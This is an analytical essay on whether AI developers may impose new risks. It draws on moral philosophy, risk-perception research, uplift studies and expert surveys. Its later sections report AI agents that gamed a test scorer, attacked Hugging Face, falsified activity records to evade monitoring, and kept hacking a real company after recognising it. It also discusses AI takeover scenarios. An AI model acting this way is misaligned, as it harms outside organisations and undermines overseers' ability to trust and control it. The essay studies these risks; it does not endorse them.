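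A government licence to build a risky capability would have to respect the rights of the people it put at risk, so a majority couldn't use it to sacrifice a minority. It would also have no authority outside that government's jurisdiction. A pandemic that began with an American AI model could kill more people in India than in the United States, and to claim authority over that risk, the developer would need an international agreement that India had joined. Defenders may reply that countries already put foreigners at risk without asking them, for example by building nuclear plants near a border. But an accident at such a plant would do most of its damage fairly close to home, among people who can vote for or against the government that allowed it.

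## Whether creating a danger is worse than living with one

A developer who has exposed people to a risk without their consent might argue that those people were already in danger. Criminals were attacking hospitals before anyone trained GPT-6 Cyber, and new flu viruses emerge naturally. These are background risks, which remain if nobody acts, whereas a created risk exists because someone chose to make its source.

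People who have to live with some background risks can consistently object when a company adds a new risk of about the same size, if creating a danger is worse than leaving one in place. Many people believe it is, but they often conflate three distinctions: between natural and human causes, between risks that people accept and risks that others impose on them, and between doing harm and allowing it.

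### An asteroid and a machine

Suppose a space agency finds an asteroid that has a 1% chance of hitting a city and killing its million inhabitants. The agency could deflect it with a rocket but doesn't. In another city of the same size, a company builds a machine that makes cheap electricity and has a 1% chance of exploding and killing everyone there. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths in each city. Most people would probably blame the company more than the agency, but the cases differ in several ways.

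Whether a danger comes from nature seems to matter very little in itself. Suppose that instead of the asteroid, the city faced an equally dangerous store of nerve gas, buried under it by a long-vanished government, and the agency could remove the gas for the price of the rocket. The agency would have as much reason to deal with the gas as with the asteroid, even though people made the gas. A danger's origin does affect the evidence, because craters show how often asteroids hit, while there is no such record for a new machine.

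The asteroid case changes if a mining company tows the asteroid closer to Earth for its metal, raising the chance of a collision from zero to 1%. The asteroid is still natural, but the company has created the risk, and it seems about as much to blame as the company with the machine. The mining company has done something to the city, whereas the agency merely allowed something to happen. Philosophers call the view that this difference matters the doctrine of doing and allowing. As Unruh (2023) puts it in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, "everything else being equal".

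Whether people consented to a danger is a separate question from whether someone created it. Suppose everyone in the machine's city is an adult who moved there for the cheap electricity, understood the danger and can leave. They have accepted the risk, so the company is far less to blame, although it still created the danger. People can also accept a natural danger, though the people under the asteroid did not. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, imagines an old hermit without family who swims for pleasure although he might drown, and considers this much less problematic than imposing a risk on somebody else.

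A frontier AI capability resembles the original machine, because its developer creates the danger and most of the people exposed haven't agreed to it. Dangers that already exist do nothing to shrink it. If one city faced both the asteroid and the machine, and the two risks were independent, the chance of destruction would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

or nearly double. The asteroid would help to excuse the machine only if the machine could deflect asteroids.

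### Why making a danger might be worse

The first city would be in the same danger if the space agency didn't exist, but the second city would be safe if the company didn't exist. This is the plainest reason for holding the company responsible in a way that the agency isn't. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Christian Munthe, who holds that "creating risks always has a morally significant price" and that people should avoid creating them unless they have reasons that make it worthwhile.

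The company also gains from a danger that other people bear. It puts the inhabitants at risk without asking them, though it doesn't use them as tools, since the machine would run just as well beside an empty city. Knutsson thinks that imposing a risk is worse when the person who decides is also the one who benefits. He objects especially to risking great harm for what he calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. On this view, a capability's purpose matters a good deal. Protecting hospital computers plainly reduces something bad. Making entertaining videos comes closer to a pure benefit, though Knutsson allows that even entertainment can relieve boredom.

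It is also easier to avoid creating a danger than to remove one. The company can avoid wronging the city by doing nothing, and all other companies can do the same at once. But the agency has to pay for a rocket, and nobody could afford to remove every natural danger. This probably explains much of the difference in blame. If the agency could have deflected the asteroid by pressing a button and didn't, it would look nearly as bad as the company.

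MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, discuss a case from Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think she should stop, even though driving on would save more lives. The doctrine of doing and allowing can't explain this verdict alone, because if she drove on she would be actively saving the five as well as actively harming the one. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore follow Shelly Kagan in adding the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to give others an equally large benefit. On this principle, an AI developer can't justify a dangerous model just by showing that its benefits would be as large as its harms.

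A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will reply that someone who dies in the explosion loses no more than someone killed by the asteroid. *Risk within Reason*, a critique of how society manages dangers to life, argues that people often give too much weight to risks that come from action rather than inaction, and to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies. This habit can lead to more deaths. Suppose a mayor can afford to remove either a 2% risk from an asteroid or a 1% risk from somebody else's machine, each threatening a million people. If she gives created risks three times the weight, she will remove the machine and leave the city with 10,000 more expected deaths than if she had removed the asteroid.

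The consequentialist is right about the mayor, but the mayor created neither danger, so a believer in the doctrine can agree that she should count all deaths alike and still hold that the company may not build the machine. The reply is also a weaker defense of the developer than it seems. Even if creating a danger is only as bad as ignoring one, an agency would be doing something terrible if it ignored a 1% risk to a million people that it could easily prevent.

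### What people tolerate

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk people accept. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error. If so, accident statistics would show how much risk the public accepts for a given benefit. Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

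Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, retrace how he arrived at that number. Starr plotted the risk of each activity against its estimated benefit and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. He took both to follow the rule

risk ∝ benefit³

so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. The voluntary curve lay about three powers of ten above the involuntary one, which makes a factor of 1,000.

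The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves to his remaining data. In their fit, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8 power for voluntary ones. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio describes the gap between them at every level of benefit.

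The data points themselves were also uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much of the American economy depended on it, but an estimate based on the utilities' output was only about $100. Otway and Cohen still think people care whether they can control or avoid a risk, but they regard any exact ratio drawn from these data as speculative.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues used questionnaires instead of accident records. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies and say how much safer each should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be. Respondents judged the risk too high in half of the cases, which doesn't fit Starr's assumption that society had already found the best balance of risk and benefit. They tended to accept more risk where they saw more benefit,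 as Starr had claimed, but whether a risk was voluntary no longer looked like the main thing that made it acceptable. Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe seem to matter as well.

These features tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much voluntariness matters on its own. In *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed in 35 years, and participants tended to see involuntary risks as uncontrollable and new. Voluntariness contributed more to how much people dreaded a risk than it had in 1978, which gives Starr some support. However, participants rated skiing the most voluntary activity, and those who had assessed its dangers wanted it to be about 12 times safer on average. They rated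 handguns the most dangerous item but considered them roughly safe enough. With so few participants, the exact figures aren't very reliable, but they show nothing like a constant factor of 1,000.

Even if a factor reliably predicted which risks people tolerate, it wouldn't show that creating a danger is worse than leaving one alone. Starr compared voluntary with involuntary risks and grouped natural hazards with aircraft and power stations on the involuntary curve, so his comparison doesn't separate created dangers from existing ones. Tolerance also doesn't show that a risk is fair. A town may put up with a poisoned river for fifty years because nobody knows about the poison or because the factory owns the local newspaper. Attitudes can point to features that may matter morally, such as control and fairness, but showing that they do matter takes a separate argument.

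### A danger that lasts and a danger that comes once

The appeal to background danger is more persuasive if the new technology might end that danger. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, as a city's risk from asteroids does while it has no defence against them. A step risk comes from a transition and is incurred only once, as when the city switches on a powerful and untested asteroid defence.

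If a background danger has a probability r of striking in any one year, its probability of striking within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This equals a step risk of s when

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − r)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a step risk of 10%, n is about 105 years.

| Background risk per year | Years to equal a 1% step risk | Years to equal a 10% step risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
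| 0.1% | 10 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,054 |

On these assumptions, a society that faces a 0.1% risk of destruction every year might sensibly accept a one-time 10% risk of destruction to remove the yearly risk for good, if the yearly risk would otherwise last much more than a century. Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence to risky surgery has the same structure.

But the society can also delay the step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research reduces the step risk by a tenth every year. Waiting one year then lowers it from 10% to 9% and adds 0.1% in background risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 22 years, until the step risk is close to 1%. The combined risk is then about 3%, compared with 10% if the society takes the step today. A background danger justifies hurrying only if it is large compared with the reduction in step risk that a delay would bring.

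AI capabilities also don't fit the idea of a single step very well. A model that can attack hospitals is worth stealing for as long as its files exist, so building it creates a new state risk. The model may reduce the danger from human hackers, but is unlikely to end it.

The calculation also treats a death from a created risk as no worse than a death from a background risk. Someone who thinks the reasons against doing harm are five times as strong as those against allowing it might count a 10% created risk like a 50% background risk. At 0.1% a year, the background danger would take about 693 years to reach 50%. Nobody has established that five is the right number, but most people who accept the doctrine think doing harm is permissible if it prevents enough harm. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of killing one person to save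 billions. A ban on creating dangers therefore needn't be absolute, and it could allow a developer to build a capability if there is strong evidence that it would end a much greater danger.

### An argument against doing almost anything

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who give extra weight to doing harm must forbid nearly all action. Their argument depends on unforeseeable harms, whereas a right against all risk leads to a similar paralysis because of small, foreseeable dangers.

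Suppose you drive to the supermarket for milk. You briefly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. That child will grow up, delay other people and change who is born after them. Some of these new people will have fatal car accidents, and others will take the place of people who would have caused such accidents. Over the centuries, your trip may lead to thousands of deaths and, as far as anyone can tell, prevent about as many.

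A consequentialist can let the two cancel out, but someone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry can't. If the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life, the balance is

1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000

and the milk won't make up for that. People will die if you stay at home too, but you will merely have allowed it. You should therefore do as little as possible.

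MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that this is a reason to reject the principles that lead to it. To show that the principles do lead there, they imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them wins a dollar, and the roll will either save a life or kill somebody, depending on the score. People who believe in a constraint against harm would refuse to roll, and MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the shop is much the same gamble.

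One reply, drawn from James Lenman, is that people needn't consider effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen suspect that "foreseeable" can only mean "probable enough", and they argue that no fixed probability can serve as the limit. Suppose you decide that you may ignore a button's chance of killing one person because that chance is just below the limit. If you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, you clearly have to reconsider.

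Another reply is that you haven't done harm if it results from somebody else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictatorship, knowing that it will murder civilians with them. He takes an active part in the harm even though other people do the shooting. This answer also counts against an AI developer who disclaims all responsibility for misuse.

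A more promising reply is that the trip to the supermarket makes nobody's prospects worse. It is as likely to save any given stranger as to kill him, and the shopper gets the milk, so nobody could object beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will not let it stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance might improve everybody's prospects, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. Some people will disagree, particularly those who already accept ambulances that run red lights.

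It is also unclear whether sitting still avoids doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have done more than allow her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't fully confident the argument requires immobility, but they expect it would require something almost as unattractive.

Their own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The intended benefits are then on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms, so the harms no longer automatically outweigh them. This permits some action, but the resulting morality is extremely demanding and still rules out most ordinary errands, such as going out to buy milk.

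### Whether foreseeability saves the case against developers

A developer could use the paralysis argument to defend its work. It could say that the objection to creating a danger relies on a principle that would forbid grocery shopping, so the principle must be false, and the company need only show that its model will do more good than harm. If this argument worked, the company would still have a lot to prove, but the risks it creates would no longer count for more than risks that already exist.

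Foreseeability probably justifies keeping more of that weight than MacAskill and Mogensen allow. Their button example refutes a fixed probability limit, but the shopper and the developer differ in another way. The shopper has no evidence that going out will lead to more deaths than staying in, and no idea how it would lead to any particular death. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had watched it find and use unknown flaws in a browser engine. The constraint could apply to harms that the evidence connects with an act, however improbable, and exclude effects on which the evidence is evenly balanced. It would then cover the button, whose dangers are known, and the ambulance, because the town knows how it would kill people.

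The enchanted dice are harder to explain because they too are about equally likely to kill someone as to save someone. A defender of the constraint could answer that leaving the dice in the box harms nobody, whereas staying at home also has unforeseeable victims. MacAskill and Mogensen would say that you merely allow those victims to die. That description of people whose deaths depend on your staying at home is disputed, and it is a much weaker basis for comparing the shopper with an AI company than the dice suggest.

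Developers can also count the benefits they foresee, such as repairs to Firefox. But they can't offset a measured ability to break into computers with a vague hope that technology usually turns out well. If they adopt MacAskill and Mogensen's solution, they have to show that a capability would improve the long-term future. A model that helped prevent engineered pandemics might qualify, and so might a campaign to stop a model that made them easier to cause.

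A developer can be responsible for causing a disaster without knowing exactly how it would happen. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a magician's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. Nobody knows how they work, but the magician tells a volunteer that if the volunteer presses the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. A volunteer who presses it kills that person. With an AI model, death is only a possibility, but a company that has evidence of that possibility can't excuse itself by saying that the model is too complicated to understand.

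## How AI dangers compare with dangers from malevolent people

An asteroid can't look for another way in when somebody blocks its path. A person can, and so can an AI agent, which makes human malice a closer comparison for dangerous AI than any natural hazard. A malevolent actor is a person or group willing to cause grave harm to others, for its own sake or as a means. Every large society contains some, and no free society locks people up merely because they might become one. A defender of risky AI could build an argument on this tolerance:

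1. Society lets people live freely and gain power, although a few of them will turn malevolent and do grave harm.
2. A misaligned AI system would be no worse than such a person.
3. If society may live with a danger, a developer may add another that is no worse.
4. Therefore, building a system that might become misaligned adds nothing morally new.

This is the parity argument, and its most appealing version concerns parents. Anyone who has a child takes a very small chance of raising a murderer, without asking the neighbours, yet hardly anybody thinks this makes having children wrong. An AI developer might ask why it shouldn't be allowed to take a similar chance.

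Premise 3 is doubtful if creating a danger is worse than living with one. But parents also create a danger when they have a child who might become malevolent, so this distinction alone doesn't answer the developer's argument. Much depends on premise 2 and on what "no worse" covers.

### One person and one system

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolent people by four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others to gain power or wealth), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Many people have these traits slightly, but Althaus and Baumann focus on the few in whom they are very strong, such as Hitler, Mao and Stalin. They admit that historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability and extremist ideologies also helped cause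 these leaders' atrocities. But they think a ruler's character can matter a good deal, at least in an autocracy. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, rose through the same party as Stalin but governed far less cruelly.

Stalin could kill millions because he had police, soldiers and clerks to carry out his orders. A cruel man without them can usually kill only a few people before somebody stops him, which is partly why society can leave cruel people free. Society tolerates them less as they gain power. Althaus and Baumann point out that an American who needs a top-secret clearance may face interviews with former spouses and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a lie-detector test, which would be unacceptable for an ordinary job. So premise 1 is true of people with ordinary abilities but much less true of people who could do catastrophic damage, and a risky AI capability should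 be compared with the second group.

The most obvious difference is motive. A malevolent person wants the harm or is willing to use it, whereas a misaligned system may do harm only in pursuit of another goal. The victim may suffer the same harm either way, but motive affects how easily other people can predict it. A man who hates his former employer will probably attack that employer, while an agent stuck on a task may attack anyone who has something it can use. The lack of malice may also make a system easier to stop. But Althaus and Baumann warn that AI systems could learn behaviour resembling malevolence, such as a readiness to make threats, if training rewarded it.

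Fear of prison deters many people, and a tyrant needs helpers, who may refuse. Neither restraint has an obvious equivalent for a model. But in other respects developers have more control over a model than police have over a suspect. They can delete it, retrain it, or read the reasoning it writes down while it works. Althaus and Baumann would like a test for malevolence that clever people can't cheat, but they know of none. They think the most dangerous people have enough self-control to stay out of prison and away from psychiatrists, and so are never diagnosed.

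The danger from an AI system differs from the danger from a single person mainly because AI systems can be copied. People could be copied too if whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain and run a replica of it on a computer, became possible. Althaus and Baumann argue that it would then be crucial to screen the first people scanned for malevolence, because their replicas might gain enormous influence. A person who could be copied would therefore call for much the same caution as an AI system.

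Copies of one AI model also share its faults, so a thousand of them may go wrong in the same way on the same day. A developer can start that many in an afternoon. Cruel people, by contrast, have different grudges, and most of them will never meet.

The parents in the appealing version of the argument choose to have a child, but they don't choose a dangerous one. Suppose genetic technology let them select for exceptional intelligence. Althaus and Baumann think such children would need particular care, because extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths "would pose risks that outweigh any plausible benefits". Nobody would defend parents who selected for a child like that because ordinary children sometimes turn out badly.

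AI developers want a system that does as it is told, not a psychopath. But they resemble parents who choose high intelligence for a child before anyone knows how to influence its conscience reliably, and who plan to have ten thousand identical children.

### One danger on top of the other

Malevolent people will still exist after an AI system is built, and some of them will use it. Comparing one AI system with one malevolent person, as Premise 2 does, wrongly treats the system as a replacement for the person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), treats malicious use, which is intentional, and "rogue AIs", where the danger arises inside the system, as separate sources of catastrophe.

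Some invented figures show how the dangers combine. Suppose a country contains 1,000 would-be mass killers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any one year, and suppose their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If an AI capability makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the result is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The country would then face about as much danger in one year as it used to face in ten, even though nobody there had become more malevolent. The system might also cause a comparable disaster by itself. The table adds an invented 2% yearly chance of that, and then shows the result if defenders use the same capability to halve the killers' new chance of success.

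| Invented situation | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 would-be killers, no AI | 1.0% |
| The same people, each ten times as likely to succeed | 9.5% |
| The same, plus a 2% risk from the system itself | 11.3% |
| The same, but defenders halve the killers' chances | 6.8% |

Even if the system were only as dangerous as the 1,000 killers were originally, it would add to the danger they pose. Someone who favors building the system should probably argue that the capability would never reach the killers, or that defenders would gain as much from it as attackers, because on these figures either would remove the largest part of the increase.

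Multiplying the number of killers by ten has practically the same effect as making each killer ten times as likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues stress the increase in numbers. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude, and the risk with it.

That conclusion is a little hasty, because being able to make a pathogen is different from wanting to release one. Nearly all of the 30,000 are presumably harmless. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world but wasn't able to. Its 1995 poison attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. Mass killing requires someone who is both willing and able, and so far few people seem to have been both. A capability that enables many more people to kill on that scale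 will enable some who are willing, even if it changes nobody's wishes.

### How much current systems help attackers

The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the best experiment on the question so far found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on laboratory tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

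Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic material for one task, and over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them.

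With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI were still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others.

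After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. If AI raised each killer's chance of success in the invented country by the same factor, the yearly danger would rise from 1% to 1.4%, or to 2.6% at the top of the range. Both figures are well below 9.5%, but somebody would still have to justify the increase.

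Hong and colleagues ran the models without the usual safety filters, which makes their test more realistic about a determined attacker. But they tested novices, the models are now more than a year old, and the researchers don't offer their result as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic later warned that its Mythos 5 model, which is stronger than those tested, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Such attackers are also more capable than the novices in the study.

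Skilled attackers seem to gain more, particularly in hacking, where the model can do the work itself and nobody needs laboratory skills. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model's output also exaggerated its successes and included login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check it.

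This account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and it doesn't show how well they would have done without AI. A state's hackers could presumably have attacked thirty organisations anyway, with more staff. The tool may mostly have saved them labour, but that still matters, because the supply of skilled labour is one limit on how many organisations a government can attack at once.

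### When nobody ordered the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than its customers get. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to examine the records, and describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

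About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI called this figure accurate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

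The agents don't seem to have acted out of malice. Many of them had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to get a passing score by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

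A human gang of 700 would have wanted money or revenge, and some of its members might have gone to the police. These agents divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found agents running small trials of falsifying the records of what they were doing. This somewhat weakens the idea that developers can rely on reading a model's reasoning. However, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

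The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a model broke into the systems of a real organisation, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests.

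The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and kept going. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, convinced itself that it wasn't, and published a malicious program that ran on 15 systems. An unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the early part of each run, when the models had good reason to believe they were in an exercise, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7 after it had recognised that the company was real.

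Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%. At OpenAI, 700 agents out of tens of thousands would be between 1% and 7%. For several reasons, these rates don't show that OpenAI's agents are hundreds of times as dangerous.

The two totals measure different things. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, across many kinds of test, whereas OpenAI's agents were all attempting one very difficult set of tasks, many of which had no known solution. The 700 agents also recruited one another, so they are closer to a single event than 700 independent ones. If one agent had not set up the main message board, the number might have been far lower. Both companies had also removed safeguards that are in the versions their customers use, so neither figure reflects ordinary use.

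The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but thinks they show the risk is no longer hypothetical.

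Figures for human misuse are no better. Anthropic caught the espionage group, but nobody knows how many attackers escaped notice or how many people asked a model for help and gave up. The evidence shows that both kinds of harm occur, but we can't yet tell which is more common.

### What experts expect

When no one can measure how often something happens, people often ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one set of estimates assuming the world carries on as usual and another assuming it takes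 practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Source of catastrophe | As usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Saeri and colleagues explain that "dangerous capabilities" includes misuse, misalignment and accidents, not just the danger from AI acting alone. The two categories overlap, so adding them together would count some disasters twice. The half-point difference between them means very little, since each figure is uncertain by at least four points either way.

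The estimates for misuse and misalignment are roughly the same size, which gives the parity argument some support. Experts don't seem to regard misaligned AI as a danger on a completely different scale from people who misuse AI. But this support is limited because both estimates are for dangers that involve AI. The experts weren't comparing a world that has a risky AI capability with one that has only ordinary criminals.

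Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, which may not match how often such events happen. The bar for financial loss is also low, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, as would a pandemic that killed two million people. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

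### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer made the model, but the criminal knew what he was doing and could have chosen otherwise. Courts often treat a free and deliberate act like his as a reason to hold him responsible instead of the people who made his tools. Similarly, we don't normally blame a locksmith's teacher for a burglary the locksmith commits.

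This excuse weakens as the danger becomes easier to foresee. A teacher who explains locks to an evening class has a better excuse than one who gives a master key to a stranger asking about empty houses. The danger is even clearer when an arms trader supplies a murderous dictatorship. Blaming the criminal also doesn't make the developer less to blame, since both can be fully to blame for the same death.

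Now suppose an agent shuts down the hospital by itself while pursuing an unrelated task. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever deserve blame, but few would say that today's systems do, and punishing one would not help the patient's family. If the system can't be blamed, the developer may be the last party in the chain who can be. Others can share the blame, such as a customer who gave an agent reckless instructions or a contractor who left a connection open. Irregular had a part in Anthropic's incidents, but Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

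OpenAI calls what happened at Hugging Face evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". But people made the decisions that led up to it, choosing to train very persistent models, test them with reduced safeguards and give them tasks that some could not solve. A team at OpenAI had also seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was. Since its own staff had seen that behavior, OpenAI would find it hard to describe the attack as a complete surprise.

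If an AI agent attacks a website, there could be nobody to prosecute. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins observes that breaking into a website is a crime only if the hacker does it knowingly. OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. The victim of such an attack might still be able to sue for the damage.

The comparison with parents is also flawed because parents' responsibility for a child fades as the child grows into an adult who can answer for his own conduct. If he murders someone at thirty, we blame him. A developer can't hand over responsibility in this way to a system that nobody can sensibly hold to account. So even if a misaligned AI harms its victims no more than a murderer would, its developer might have far more to answer for than the murderer's parents.

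The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed come close to this view. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, along with governments and other regulators. They rated members of the public among the most vulnerable and gave them little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues asked them who should deal with a risk, who is able to and who contributes to it, which isn't quite the same as asking who is to blame. Even so, the experts held developers highly responsible for misuse as well as for misalignment.

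### A human tyrant or an AI one

The comparison is hardest when either a person or an AI system could use advanced AI to take control of a country or the whole world. Tom Davidson, who studies how advanced AI could concentrate power, argued in a 2025 essay that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. He reasoned that developers train AI systems to be honest and considerate, whereas evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors. He also argued that a person who seized power would probably be worse than the average person.

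Althaus and Baumann's work supports that last step. They think malevolent people may be overrepresented among political and business leaders, because narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power and may help people gain it. They imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superhuman AI and technology that lets him live forever. Earlier tyrannies weakened when the tyrant died or his helpers deserted him, but this one might never end, and nobody would be left to restrain a sadistic ruler.

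The opposing argument is that an AI that seized power could be worse than a human tyrant. If a system seizes power against its developers' wishes, its training has evidently failed, so the good behavior of current chatbots is poor evidence of how it would rule. Most human tyrants have also cared about something that other people value, such as their families or their country's music, and they have needed subjects to rule over. An AI system with aims foreign to ours might not need people at all.

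Much of this disagreement depends on which outcome someone fears more. Extinction would be worse than life under nearly any tyrant in history, because people outlived those tyrants and rebuilt. But for someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering, a permanent regime run by a sadist could be worse than extinction. There is no track record for AI rulers, and the record for human rulers comes from a world where they depended on other people.

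Rulers' dependence on human cooperation may not last. Saeri and colleagues cite an analysis in which today's distribution of power depends on economies and states needing human labour, thought and consent. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler needs fewer people to obey him, and strikes and votes lose much of their force. A human tyrant with AI would then be more like an AI tyrant than like Stalin, who needed many people to carry out his orders.

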